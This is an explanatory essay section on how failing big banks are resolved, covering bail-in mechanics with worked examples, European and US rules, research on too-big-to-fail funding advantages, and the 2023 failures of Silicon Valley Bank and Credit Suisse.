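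The FDIC then takes over only the parent. It transfers the subsidiaries to a temporary bridge company, leaving the parent's shareholders and bondholders with claims on what remains. After valuing the group, it can give the bondholders shares in a new parent company in exchange for part of their claims. The bank's branches open as usual, and its depositors and trading partners deal with the same legal entity as before.

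Many banks' living wills use much the same method in bankruptcy. The parent sends its spare cash and capital to the subsidiaries, then files. It signs a contract in advance promising to send the money, because its own creditors might otherwise sue to get it back.

### Debt that can absorb losses

Either route needs enough debt at the parent to cover the losses. International rules therefore require G-SIBs to have total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which is capital plus long-term debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares. Since 2022 the minimum has been 18 percent of risk-weighted assets or 6.75 percent of total exposures, whichever is greater. Debt due within a year generally does not count, because lenders could take their money out before a failure.

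Writing off a failing bank's debt, or turning it into shares, is called a bail-in. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000. It owes 820 to depositors and to the suppliers and trading partners it needs for its daily work, and 120 to holders of bail-in debt. Its capital is 60. It then loses 80 on its loans:

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 920 | 920 |
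| Deposits and operating debts | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Bail-in debt | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Capital | 60 | −20 | 60 |

The loss wipes out the capital and leaves the bank 20 short of what it owes. The authority cancels the old shares and writes off 20 of the bail-in debt, which makes the bank solvent but leaves it with no capital. The authority then turns another 60 of the debt into new shares, so the bank again has capital of 60. Depositors can use their accounts and suppliers get paid without any public money.

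The former bondholders now own the bank. On paper they have lost only 20 of their 120, since they hold 40 of debt and 60 of shares. But investors may not trust a bank that has just failed. If the shares sell for half their book value, the bondholders have lost 50.

This bank can take a loss of up to 120 and still come out of a bail-in with capital of 60. A loss of 150 would use up the capital and 90 of the debt. Turning the remaining 30 into shares would leave capital of only 30, perhaps too little to reassure anyone. A loss above 180 would reach depositors and suppliers. A bail-in therefore depends on a quick and fairly accurate estimate of the loss, which is hard to make in a panic.

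### Bail-in in Europe

A 2014 European Union directive gave authorities bail-in powers, which they could use fully from 2016. An authority must first find that a bank is failing, that no private solution would save it in time and that resolution is in the public interest. Shareholders take the first losses, followed by holders of lower-ranking and then higher-ranking debt. Insured deposits, secured debts and wages are exempt, and no creditor may end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency.

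Banks also pay into resolution funds. In the euro area, an authority can normally use this money to cover losses only after shareholders and creditors have contributed an amount equal to at least 8 percent of the bank's liabilities and capital combined. For the bank in the example, that would be 80.

The first big test of Europe's rules came in June 2017, when depositors were withdrawing money from Spain's Banco Popular faster than it could pay them. Overnight, the European authorities wiped out its shareholders and about €2 billion of lower-ranking debt and sold the bank to Santander for €1. Its branches opened the next morning, and depositors lost nothing. Luis de Guindos, Spain's economy minister at the time, later cited the case as proof that Europe could keep a bank's critical services going without severe disruption (de Guindos (2025), in *From crisis to collective strength*). But he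 was defending a decision he had been involved in, and the outcome depended on a strong buyer, which a bank several times Popular's size might not have found.

Later that month, Italy handled two smaller banks, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, differently. The European authorities decided that resolving them was not in the public interest, which allowed Italy to wind them up under its own law and spend public money on them. Italy paid about €4.8 billion to help the bank Intesa Sanpaolo take over their healthy business and offered guarantees of up to €12 billion more. Shareholders and lower-ranking bondholders lost money, but ordinary bondholders did not.

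### What could go wrong in a bail-in

A bail-in restores a bank's capital but gives it no cash. If the bank in the example has 100 in cash and worried customers withdraw 150 on Monday morning, it is 50 short. Officials would have to find that money over the weekend before.

Under the Orderly Liquidation Authority, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury, at first up to 10 percent of the failed company's assets. After 30 days, or sooner if the FDIC has valued the assets, the limit rises to 90 percent of those available for repayment. Lehman Brothers reported about $600 billion of assets shortly before it failed, so its first limit would have been about $60 billion. Laurence Ball thinks the firm needed $88 billion to stay open. The FDIC must repay any loan from the company's assets or, if they are not enough, from charges on creditors and other large financial firms. Taxpayers are not supposed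 to lose money, but the government still lends in a crisis when private lenders will not.

Europe's €80 billion fund for resolving failing banks equals only 4 percent of the assets of a €2 trillion bank. In October 2025 Luis de Guindos, vice-president of the European Central Bank, said the fund's planned backstop was still not in place because not all countries had ratified the necessary treaty.

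If every country requires a cross-border banking group to keep a large share of its loss-absorbing resources locally, the group can run out in one country while having plenty in another. Suppose a group holds 60 units of these resources at a subsidiary in one country and 40 at a subsidiary in a second. If the second subsidiary loses 50, it needs 10 from the first. The first country's regulator may refuse to let the money leave, because it might need it to protect local depositors.

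Regulators from the main countries meet in crisis management groups to review whether each global systemically important bank (G-SIB) could fail in an orderly way, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025). These groups can build trust, but their members still answer to their own governments. Eurofi's *Breaking the banking union deadlock* (2026) notes that even inside the European Union, rules for individual subsidiaries trap resources despite plans to resolve whole banking groups together. The European Central Bank's speech *The exit test* (2026) is subtitled "why the single market in banking depends on how banks fail". A country has little reason to let capital leave a local subsidiary in good times unless it trusts the rest of the banking group to send it back in a failure.

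A bail-in also imposes losses on whoever owns the debt. In November 2015 Italy resolved four small banks and wiped out lower-ranking bonds that the banks had sold to their own customers, many of them ordinary savers. After a public outcry, the government arranged compensation. If other banks own the debt, a bail-in can spread the losses it is meant to contain. Suppose a bank with capital of 60 owns a third of the bail-in debt in the worked example. If the new shares sell at half their book value, the bank loses about 17, more than a quarter of its capital. For this reason, international rules discourage large banks from holding one another's loss-absorbing debt. Pension funds and insurers are safer holders because their customers cannot withdraw money as quickly, but governments may not want them to take heavy losses either.

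These difficulties revive the commitment problem. The law lets officials impose losses on creditors, but they will still weigh the harm of doing so against the cost of a rescue. They are most likely to go through with a bail-in when one bank fails because of its own mistakes. If several large banks are in trouble at once, imposing losses on one bank's creditors may make investors refuse to lend to the others, and officials may again prefer a rescue.

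### Limiting the size of banks

A limit on bank size would spare officials some of these decisions. In 2010, Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill that would have barred any bank from holding more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. It would also have capped a bank's other debts at 2 percent of GDP, roughly $300 billion at the time, and those of other financial firms at 3 percent. The largest banks would have had to shrink or split. The Obama administration opposed the amendment, and the Senate rejected it by 33 votes to 61 on May 6, 2010.

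Supporters of such a limit can point out that it takes effect before a crisis and does not rely on officials being brave during one. A smaller failing bank is also easier to sell. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, JPMorgan Chase bought it and became even larger. Large banks can also put more pressure on the politicians and regulators meant to control them. If Davies and Tracey are right that the cost advantages of the largest banks come from expected rescues, breaking them up would sacrifice little efficiency.

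The 1984 rescue of Continental Illinois weakens this argument. The bank's $40 billion of assets equalled about 1 percent of American GDP, so the proposed cap on debts would not have made it shrink. Regulators saved it mainly because of its connections to smaller banks. Farhi and Tirole's model also suggests that a break-up alone would not end rescues. If Hughes and Mester are right that large banks are cheaper to run, a break-up would raise what customers pay.

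A size limit therefore helps more with finding a buyer for a failing bank than with preventing contagion. It would probably work best alongside limits on short-term debt.

Congress settled for weaker limits, which restrict acquisitions but let a bank grow by attracting more customers. A 1994 law already stopped banks from using acquisitions to pass 10 percent of national deposits, although regulators could make exceptions for failing banks. Dodd-Frank added a similar limit based on financial companies' total liabilities. In 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, then led by Neel Kashkari, proposed a less direct way to break banks up, which was to raise capital requirements for the largest banks to 23.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, and eventually to as much as 38 percent for those that the Treasury still considered systemically important. Banks could have avoided the highest requirements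 by shrinking.

Britain separated its largest banks' businesses instead of capping their size. Since 2019 these banks have had to keep everyday deposits and payments in a legally separate company from most investment banking. This should make it easier to rescue deposits and payments without also rescuing the investment bank, although both companies can still belong to the same group.

### Lighter rules in 2025 and 2026

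On March 19, 2026, American regulators published three proposals that, together with other recent changes, would reduce the total capital required of the banking system, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). One of the proposals would change the surcharge for G-SIBs.

Two lobby groups for large banks, BPI and Financial Services Forum (2026), complain that the Federal Reserve has not adjusted its second surcharge formula for a decade of economic growth. That formula uses fixed numbers from 2015, while the international score divides a bank's business by a worldwide total that changes every year. If every bank grew by 50 percent, the American scores would rise by 50 percent and the international scores would stay the same. The Federal Reserve proposes a one-time adjustment of 20 percent and then yearly adjustments for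 growth. Surcharges would still be above the international standard, according to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*.

The banks have a point, because a larger economy can absorb a larger loss, but a bank that grows in line with the economy does not become easier to close.

Other parts of the proposal are easier to defend. The Federal Reserve would average a bank's figures over time and raise the surcharge in smaller steps, according to Forvis Mazars' *An Overview of the Modernization of the US Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Averaging would give banks less reason to cut their derivatives in December and rebuild them in January, and smaller steps would reduce the reward for landing just below a threshold. By December 1, 2026, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the new surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III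 Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The Federal Reserve has changed its stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and help set its capital requirement. In September its board voted 6 to 1 to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a bank's estimated losses rise from 2 to 4 percent of risk-weighted assets, the average is 3 percent. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but slower to respond when a bank takes on more risk.

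The Federal Reserve is also considering raising the asset thresholds for its stricter rules and updating them every five years for inflation and growth (The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*). Fixed thresholds become stricter as prices rise, but higher ones would let more mid-sized banks grow without the planning and capital that would help regulators handle their failure.

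British banks must separate their everyday business from their other activities once they hold enough core deposits, and in 2025 the government raised that threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion. Since January 2026 the Bank of England has generally expected banks to issue bail-in debt once they reach between £25 billion and £40 billion of assets, up from between £15 billion and £25 billion. For smaller banks, a 2025 law lets the Bank of England use money from a levy on the banking industry to recapitalize a failing bank before a sale. More British banks can therefore operate without bail-in debt, and if one fails, other banks will bear some of the cost.

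The European Central Bank (ECB) wants simpler rules without lower requirements. In April 2026 the ECB (2026) proposed merging five of the European capital buffers into two and letting capital move freely within banking groups across the euro area. It saw no evidence that existing requirements had held back lending. European banks want more relief and argue that American rivals face lighter rules. In November the ECB supervisor Machado rejected their case, according to Portfolio's *Üzent az EKB vezetője* (2026). He doubted that large American banks face much lighter rules and said that regulators must keep working on the cost of resolution so that the size of banks does not burden taxpayers.

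## What borrowing costs show about the reforms

If the rules made after 2008 persuaded lenders that a large bank can fail, its debt should now cost more for the same risk, and it appears to. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for large banks, reports that insuring the debt of the biggest American banks against default cost roughly 0.25 percent a year in 2007 and 1 percent in 2022, while the banks' capital rose from $297 billion to $997 billion. The group argues that safer banks would pay more only if lenders expected to lose more in a failure, which would mean they expected fewer rescues.

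### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Regulators wanted to make bank failures rarer and rescues less likely, but the first change lowers a bank's credit spread and the second raises it. In the earlier example, a bank with a 2 percent chance of failing and a 75 percent chance of rescue paid a spread of 30 basis points. If extra capital halves the chance of failure and new laws cut the chance of rescue to 50 percent, the spread is still 30 basis points, so comparing the spreads alone would suggest that the reforms had no effect.

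Lenders also charge more for the same risk when they are nervous. The Forum compares the end of a long boom with a year of falling share prices, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with rescues. Its capital figures also overstate the gain in safety, because the banks had grown and a bigger bank needs more capital to be equally safe. The Forum may still be right, but it would need to estimate how risky the banks were in each period to support its argument.

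### The chance of a rescue in the United States

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) made such an estimate for Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They fitted a model to the banks' accounts and to the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices indicate how close investors think a bank is to insolvency, and debt prices indicate how much lenders expect to lose if it becomes insolvent. After allowing for the risk of insolvency, they found that wholesale debt, which banks sell to professional investors, cost these banks about 170 percent more after the crisis than before it.

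*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) uses a model to estimate the chance that an insolvent bank would be rescued. The estimate was about 95 percent before the crisis, fell to around 90 percent afterwards, and later went as low as 80 percent. It still averaged about 87 percent.

Debt costs nearly tripled, though the chance of a rescue fell only from 95 to 87 percent, because lenders lose money only when no rescue comes. The chance of that rose from 5 to 13 percent, a factor of 2.6. If lenders would charge a bank 120 basis points with no hope of a rescue, they would charge it 6 when the chance of a rescue is 95 percent and about 16 when it is 87 percent, which still leaves the bank most of its discount.

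The estimated levels are much less certain than the change. In *Still Too Big to Fail?* (2020), Duffie described an earlier draft of the same research, in which the chance of a rescue fell from 65 percent to about 20 percent. The published model gives a higher chance of a rescue after the crisis than the draft gave before it. However, the chance of no rescue rose by a factor of 2.3 in the draft, close to the published increase. All of these figures include the extra weight that investors give to losses in bad times, so they are not plain forecasts.

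Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, separated the causes of higher spreads by looking at whether spreads and the risk of failure moved together. If a bank's loans get worse, both its spread and its chance of failing rise. If lenders stop expecting a rescue, its spread also rises, but the bank responds to more expensive debt by borrowing less, which makes it safer. Large American banks' spreads were 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. In Falasconi's model, lower expectations of a rescue raised spreads by 28 basis points and weaker finances, such as poorer loans, raised them by 18, while tighter capital rules lowered them by 12.

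In the same model, the chance of a rescue fell from about 94 percent before 2008 to 75 percent around the time of the Dodd-Frank Act, then slowly rose to about 85 percent. If this is right, lenders doubted rescues most in the first years after the law and have doubted them somewhat less since.

Acharya and colleagues found that large firms' spreads were no less sensitive to risk than smaller firms' after 2012, which also points to a decline in the implicit guarantee. But a 2016 draft of their research had found no significant effect of the Dodd-Frank Act, so the result depends partly on the years a study covers.

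### The cost of capital after living wills

Cetorelli and Traina (2021), in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, examined a single reform, the requirement that large American banks write living wills. They measured each bank's cost of capital, the average return that its shareholders and lenders require. To estimate what this cost would have been without the rule, they used synthetic control, which compares each bank under the rule with a weighted mix of banks outside it whose cost of capital had followed a similar path before the rule's announcement. If a bank and its mix both had a cost of 5 percent before the announcement, and the bank's cost later fell to 4.5 percent while the mix's fell to 4.3 percent, the estimated effect of the rule would be an increase of 20 basis points.

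Cetorelli and Traina found that living wills raised banks' cost of capital by 22 basis points, about a tenth of their total funding costs. They interpret this as a cut of $42 billion a year in the too-big-to-fail subsidy. The effect was stronger at banks that had looked systemically important before the announcement. They found no clear effect on deposits, which makes sense because insurance already protected many depositors, whether or not they expected a rescue.

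The increase came mainly from equity, which is harder to interpret. Shareholders benefit from cheap debt, and Duffie estimated in a 2020 article that subsidies to debt accounted for about 31 percent of the largest American banks' stock market value before the crisis. Losing such a subsidy lowers the share price, but shareholders require a higher return only if they also think the shares have become riskier. They might think so if they had expected a government to limit their losses in a disaster. But nobody can observe the return shareholders require, so researchers have to estimate it.

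Interest on new bonds measures lenders' expectations more directly. Cetorelli and Traina separately tested bonds issued from 2009 to 2016 and found that spreads at banks under the rule rose by about 20 basis points relative to those of other American financial firms.

Cetorelli and Traina acknowledge that the comparison banks are a weakness. The ten smallest banks under the rule had average assets of about $90 billion, while the ten largest outside it averaged about $30 billion, so no mix of the smaller banks closely resembles JPMorgan Chase. The Dodd-Frank Act also imposed other requirements on large banks in the same years, which may account for some of the 22 basis points.

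### Years when large banks paid more

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared bond spreads at large and small American bank holding companies in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It ran 42 statistical models, according to Finadium's *Too big to fail and bank funding costs*. Large companies had paid less to borrow than smaller ones during the crisis, but for 2011 to 2013, more than half of the models showed large companies paying more, given the average credit risk in each year.

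This reversal does not show that lenders had stopped expecting rescues. Suppose lenders charge large banks 10 basis points more because of some risk the models miss. In a calm year, an expected rescue might save those banks 5 basis points, so they pay 5 more than small banks. In a crisis, it might save them 50, so they pay 40 less. GAO officials similarly warned, in testimony quoted by American Banker, that large banks could again borrow more cheaply than small ones if credit risk rose.

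The GAO also interviewed investors and other market participants. Many thought the reforms had reduced but not eliminated the likelihood of a government rescue.

### European banks and their home states

American banks all depend on one federal government for help, while a European bank depends largely on its home state. In *Systemic at Home*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, Deen and Dimitrov (2026) therefore measured banks against their home economies, using the price of default insurance on 32 banks in 13 countries from 2008 to 2024. In 2024, twelve of these banks had assets worth more than half of their home country's GDP.

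Insurance on the debt of banks above this line cost an average of 75 basis points, compared with 301 for the others. Much of that gap arose because the larger banks were healthier or based in countries with stronger public finances. Deen and Dimitrov adjusted for capital, bad loans, profits, cash and subordinated debt, and for whether a bank was based in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal or Spain. After these adjustments, insurance on the larger banks' debt cost 31.5 percent less than insurance on the debt of comparable banks, a saving of about 35 basis points.

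Being on the official list of G-SIBs made no measurable difference after these adjustments. The list includes Deutsche Bank, whose assets equal 32 percent of Germany's GDP, but not Danske Bank, whose assets equal 128 percent of Denmark's.

The result depends on the size threshold Deen and Dimitrov choose. The discount is about 35 percent if the threshold is 47 percent of GDP, the level that best fits the data. At 80 percent, only four banks are above the threshold and the discount is no longer statistically reliable. None of the twelve larger banks comes from the five countries in the location adjustment, so the comparison depends largely on those twelve banks and on seven smaller ones from outside those countries, four of them German.

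If lenders expected no help for smaller banks, a 31.5 percent discount would imply a 31.5 percent chance of rescue for the larger ones. If they gave the smaller banks a 50 percent chance of rescue, the same discount would imply a chance of about 66 percent for the larger ones. By the paper's own formulas, 31.5 percent is therefore a lower bound on the chance of a rescue, though the paper at one point calls it an upper bound.

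The larger banks' advantage peaked at more than 150 basis points during the crisis years. It later shrank in basis points because spreads fell at all banks, but it grew as a share of what the banks would otherwise pay. Using only data from 2014 to 2024, after the European Union had adopted its bail-in law, Deen and Dimitrov found a discount of about 39 percent. Their data begin in 2008, so they cannot show whether the advantage is larger or smaller than before the crisis.

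The discount also shrinks when lenders become less confident in a large bank's home government. In one version of the estimate, the bank's spread is about 29 percent below its peers' when insurance on the government's debt costs 20 basis points, but only 15 percent below when it costs 60. The link is statistically reliable in three of the four versions. The fourth compares banks on the same day without adjusting for each bank's lasting characteristics. Weak public finances may therefore explain why the proportional discount was smaller during the crisis, when several governments were struggling to borrow.

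### Canada before the reforms

*Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (Beyhaghi, D'Souza and Roberts, 2013) covers Canada's six largest banks from 1990 to 2010. Its data end too early to test the reforms, but they show that lenders can expect government help for a long time even if the government never has to give it. Canada had no history of bailouts. After a major bank failed in 1923, governments backed mergers of weak banks with stronger ones, and lenders came to assume that the large survivors were safe.

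Beyhaghi and colleagues found that, after allowing for risk, the six paid about 80 basis points less than smaller banks on deposits and 70 less on subordinated debt. Some of this gap was probably an ordinary benefit of size, because even the smallest of the six had more assets than all domestic banks outside the group combined.

Investors charged the six banks more for subordinated debt when those banks took more risk, but not for ordinary senior debt. A bail-in law that can impose losses on senior bondholders might therefore change their behaviour most. Testing this would require Canadian data from after the law changed.

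### How the advantage can shrink and still last

The Financial Stability Board (2021), which had helped to coordinate the reforms, concluded in its evaluation that investors saw them as credible and that banks had become easier to resolve. According to Finadium, the evaluation also found that the funding advantages of systemically important banks had declined since 2012 but remained. The economist Martin Hellwig argued in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a response to the draft evaluation, that too big to fail "is still with us".

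Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure large banks' advantage in basis points or as a share of what small banks pay. Suppose that small banks pay 300 basis points in a crisis and large banks pay 200, while in calmer years they pay 90 and 60. The large banks' advantage has fallen from 100 basis points to 30, but they still pay a third less. The smaller gap saves them less money, but lenders' expectations of a rescue may not have changed.

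Studies also differ in what they compare a large bank with. Berndt and colleagues compare banks with their own past, while Deen and Dimitrov compare large banks with smaller ones at the same time. Suppose the chance of no rescue was 20 percent for large banks and 30 percent for smaller ones, and the reforms doubled both, to 40 and 60 percent. Every bank would pay twice as much for the same risk, so a comparison with the past would show a steep decline in expected rescues. A comparison with smaller banks would still show the same one-third discount for large ones. European reforms could therefore have made lenders more cautious about all banks without removing the advantage of the largest.

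The evidence that the implicit guarantee weakened is stronger for the United States than for Europe. American lenders charged large banks more after the crisis, even after researchers adjusted for risk. Spreads on new bonds and the estimated cost of equity both rose. But according to published estimates, lenders still thought a rescue was much more likely than not.

### What prices cannot separate

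The price of a bank's debt reflects both the chance of a rescue and the loss that lenders would suffer without one. If lenders see a 13 percent chance of no rescue and a 60 percent loss in that case, they expect to lose 7.8 percent of their money on average when the bank fails. A 10 percent chance of no rescue and a 78 percent loss would produce the same average, so researchers have to make assumptions about one number to estimate the other.

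Bail-in debt makes the guarantee harder to measure, because it takes losses before senior debt does. The default insurance in Deen and Dimitrov's study covers senior debt, so a bank with a lot of bail-in debt could have a low spread even if nobody expected a rescue. They adjust for subordinated debt, but if the adjustment misses part of the protection from bail-in debt, some of the apparent guarantee is actually an effect of the new rules.

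The estimates also don't show whether the new laws or Lehman's failure changed lenders' minds. In Falasconi's model, the chance of a rescue began to fall around Lehman's collapse, before Congress had passed any reform. Duffie attributes the change to both Lehman's failure and the development of bail-in. If lenders were mainly reacting to Lehman, their doubts about a rescue might fade with the memory, whereas a credible law could keep them cautious for longer. When Duffie wrote in 2020, no government had tried a bail-in on an extremely large bank, so lenders had only prices and promises to go on.

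## The bank failures of 2023 as a test of the new rules

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested whether the new rules covered the right banks. It was not on the G-SIB list, yet within two days of closing it, American regulators promised to protect all its depositors. The failure of Credit Suisse, which was on the list, tested whether officials would use the rules on a bank that was plainly covered. Swiss officials had a finished plan to impose the bank's losses on creditors and the legal power to carry it out, but nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, they arranged a publicly supported sale instead.

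### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served venture capital firms and the young technology companies they invest in. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and roughly nine-tenths of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the deposit money into long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. For instance, a ten-year bond paying 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4 percent.

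On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise new capital, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Financial Stability Board's review of that spring's failures. Its share price fell 60 percent the next day. Many of its customers belonged to the same business circles, read the same social media posts and had accounts at other banks. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, which together came to most of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Continental Illinois had lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

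Silicon Valley Bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have enough suitable collateral ready. California's banking regulator closed it on March 10, 2023. The FDIC at first treated it like any other failed bank. It moved the insured deposits to a new bank and told uninsured depositors they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest.

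That arrangement lasted two days. Depositors at other banks began moving their money, and Signature Bank in New York, with $110 billion in assets, faced a run. On Sunday, March 12, the authorities invoked the systemic risk exception for both banks, which let the FDIC protect all of their depositors.

Shareholders of the two banks lost their investments, and the boards and most senior executives lost their jobs. FDIC staff expected bondholders and other unsecured creditors to recover nothing. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured deposits would cost $14.2 billion at Silicon Valley Bank and $1.6 billion at Signature, and it had to recover these costs through a special charge on other banks. The FSB concludes that the United States resolved its failed banks without bailing out shareholders or unsecured creditors. This is true of the shareholders and bondholders, but uninsured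 depositors, who are also creditors, lost nothing.

The Federal Reserve also offered loans to banks that had not failed. They could borrow for up to a year against the face value of safe bonds, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would have sold for $80. This made them less likely to have to sell bonds at a loss, as Silicon Valley Bank had done.

### Protection that nobody had promised

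The run is evidence that many depositors did not expect a rescue. Some may have withdrawn their money only to avoid a delay in paying their staff, but a depositor sure of immediate repayment has little reason to run. Silicon Valley Bank therefore probably gained little from an implicit guarantee before March 2023, although its depositors benefited greatly from the protection they later received.

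A rescue gives depositors at similar banks more reason to expect one next time. The FSB raises this moral hazard concern and notes that uninsured depositors at smaller banks might not receive the same treatment. Small banks complained of similar unequal treatment after the rescue of Continental.

According to the review, American officials acted more because other banks had similar businesses and funding than because the failed banks were large. This resembles the "too many to fail" problem. Silicon Valley Bank's failure was dangerous mainly because it alarmed depositors at other banks, and the official score for banks, which is based on size, complexity and payments, does not measure that danger.

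First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $230 billion in assets and 68 percent of its deposits uninsured, survived until May 1. The authorities did not invoke the exception, because JPMorgan Chase agreed to take over all the deposits and most of the assets. The deal made the largest American bank larger and cost the FDIC an estimated $13 billion. First Republic's uninsured depositors were protected as fully as Silicon Valley Bank's.

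Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary had only £11.6 billion in assets, and the Bank of England had planned to put it through an ordinary bank insolvency if it failed. On March 10, customers withdrew about 30 percent of its deposits in five or six hours. The Bank of England announced the insolvency that day, but by Monday it had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. In the speech *The evolution of the Bank’s approach to resolution*, Bank of England deputy governor Ramsden (2026) points out that this resolution exposed no public funds to loss, and names flexibility as the main lesson. The sale shows that officials may abandon the plan for even a small bank during the weekend of its failure, and that they can protect depositors without public money if a buyer appears in time.

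American regulators had little time to plan for any of these failures. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. No rule required the bank to issue long-term debt to absorb losses, as G-SIBs must. Protecting its uninsured depositors cost $14.2 billion, about 7 percent of its assets. Long-term debt of roughly that amount, ranking behind deposits, could have absorbed the loss, and depositors who knew it was there might not have run.

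In August 2023, American agencies proposed requiring large regional banks to issue such debt. Authorities in the European Union, Britain, Hong Kong, Canada and several other places already apply similar requirements to some banks outside the G-SIB list, according to the FSB (2024).

### Credit Suisse's last months

Credit Suisse was Switzerland's second-largest bank and a G-SIB. After years of losses and scandals, it faced a first run in October 2022, when rumours about its solvency spread on social media and clients withdrew as much as 12 to 15 billion Swiss francs a day (a franc was then worth roughly a dollar). The bank had about 230 billion francs in cash and assets it could sell easily, and it got through October without borrowing from the central bank.

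The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had begun intensive crisis planning that summer. It worked with American and British authorities on a bail-in and valued the bank twice for that purpose, in November and March. By then it could have put a resolution into effect within five days.

A second run on Credit Suisse began on March 15, 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had just failed, Credit Suisse had delayed its annual accounts, and one of its largest shareholders had ruled out investing more. Credit Suisse asked the Swiss central bank for 50 billion francs. That evening the central bank and the regulator FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday, March 19, FINMA considered it no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital was still above the legal minimum.

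### The choice on March 19

The FSB reports that the Swiss authorities considered a merger, a resolution and nationalization. They rejected nationalization early, because they thought it would cost taxpayers more and do less to stabilize the bank. The other two options would have treated investors and the state very differently:

| | Prepared resolution | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
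| AT1 bonds, 16 billion francs | Written off | Written off |
| Bail-in bonds, more than 50 billion francs | Turned into shares | Keep their full value |
| New central bank lending | Up to 100 billion francs, guaranteed by the state | Two facilities of up to 100 billion francs each, one guaranteed by the state |
| State guarantee on assets | None | Up to 9 billion francs, after UBS has lost 5 billion |
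| The bank | Reopens under new managers | Becomes part of UBS |

Under the resolution plan, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times what large banks usually hold. The plan would have spared the state the guarantee on assets, but the bank would still have needed an enormous public loan.

The sale also required emergency legislation. The government suspended the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. Through one of its two facilities, the central bank lent without collateral, relying instead on a right to be repaid before other creditors if the borrower went bankrupt.

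### Why officials set the plan aside

Officials feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders, a week after several American banks had failed, would make investors refuse to lend to other banks. They also doubted that a bail-in would end the run, because Credit Suisse was short of cash and trust, and a bail-in mainly provides capital. Clients would have had to decide on Monday morning whether to leave their money with a bank that had failed the day before. If they kept leaving, the bank would have used up its new capital, and bankruptcy would have been the only option left. A sale to UBS could give those clients a bank with a strong owner immediately.

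American securities law was a further complication. US investors held a significant portion of the bail-in bonds, and turning bonds into shares counts as a sale of securities, which the seller must register or show to be exempt. The US securities regulator does not approve exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. The regulator's staff also thought the necessary financial disclosures would be hard to prepare over a weekend. FINMA had worked out an approach it expected to comply with the law, but nobody had tried it on a bank this large.

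Critics think the officials exaggerated the danger of a bail-in. The 13 large investors whom the FSB interviewed in July 2023 had mostly expected a resolution, and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. A Swiss expert group found that most of the people it interviewed considered the risk of a global financial crisis much less serious than the central bank and the finance ministry did. Foreign regulators told the FSB that they had been ready to support the resolution. These judgments deserve some weight, but they came after the panic had passed, and none of the people who made them would have taken the blame if a bail-in had gone wrong.

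In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that Credit Suisse's own directors and managers were mainly responsible for the bank's collapse. It also concluded that the authorities had averted a global financial crisis in March 2023. Nobody can check this second conclusion directly, because it depends on what would have followed a bail-in.

A more practical criticism is that officials had prepared only one kind of resolution. In principle, they could have used a resolution to wipe out Credit Suisse's shareholders, impose losses on its bondholders in the usual order, and then sell the bank to UBS. The bank would still have had a strong new owner to reassure clients. The authorities had never planned for this because they thought a G-SIB was too large and complex to transfer whole, yet they arranged such a transfer over the weekend. The FSB now advises authorities to prepare more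 than one resolution method, or a combination.

### The bonds that lost everything

Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds pay interest like other bonds but count as part of a bank's capital. If the bank gets into serious trouble, they turn into shares or lose some or all of their value, depending on the contract. Investors usually receive a higher interest rate for this risk. Credit Suisse's contracts provided for a complete write-off under certain conditions, and FINMA decided that the public support for the sale met them.

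The AT1 bonds had a face value of about 16 billion francs and a market value of about 5 billion just before the write-off. Their holders got nothing, while shareholders, who normally bear losses first, got 3 billion francs of UBS shares. The bondholders argue that this reversed the proper order. The Swiss government and FINMA reply that the bonds' fine print had disclosed the conditions, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. Under the planned resolution, both bondholders and shareholders would have received nothing. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and Hong Kong soon issued statements to reassure other AT1 investors.

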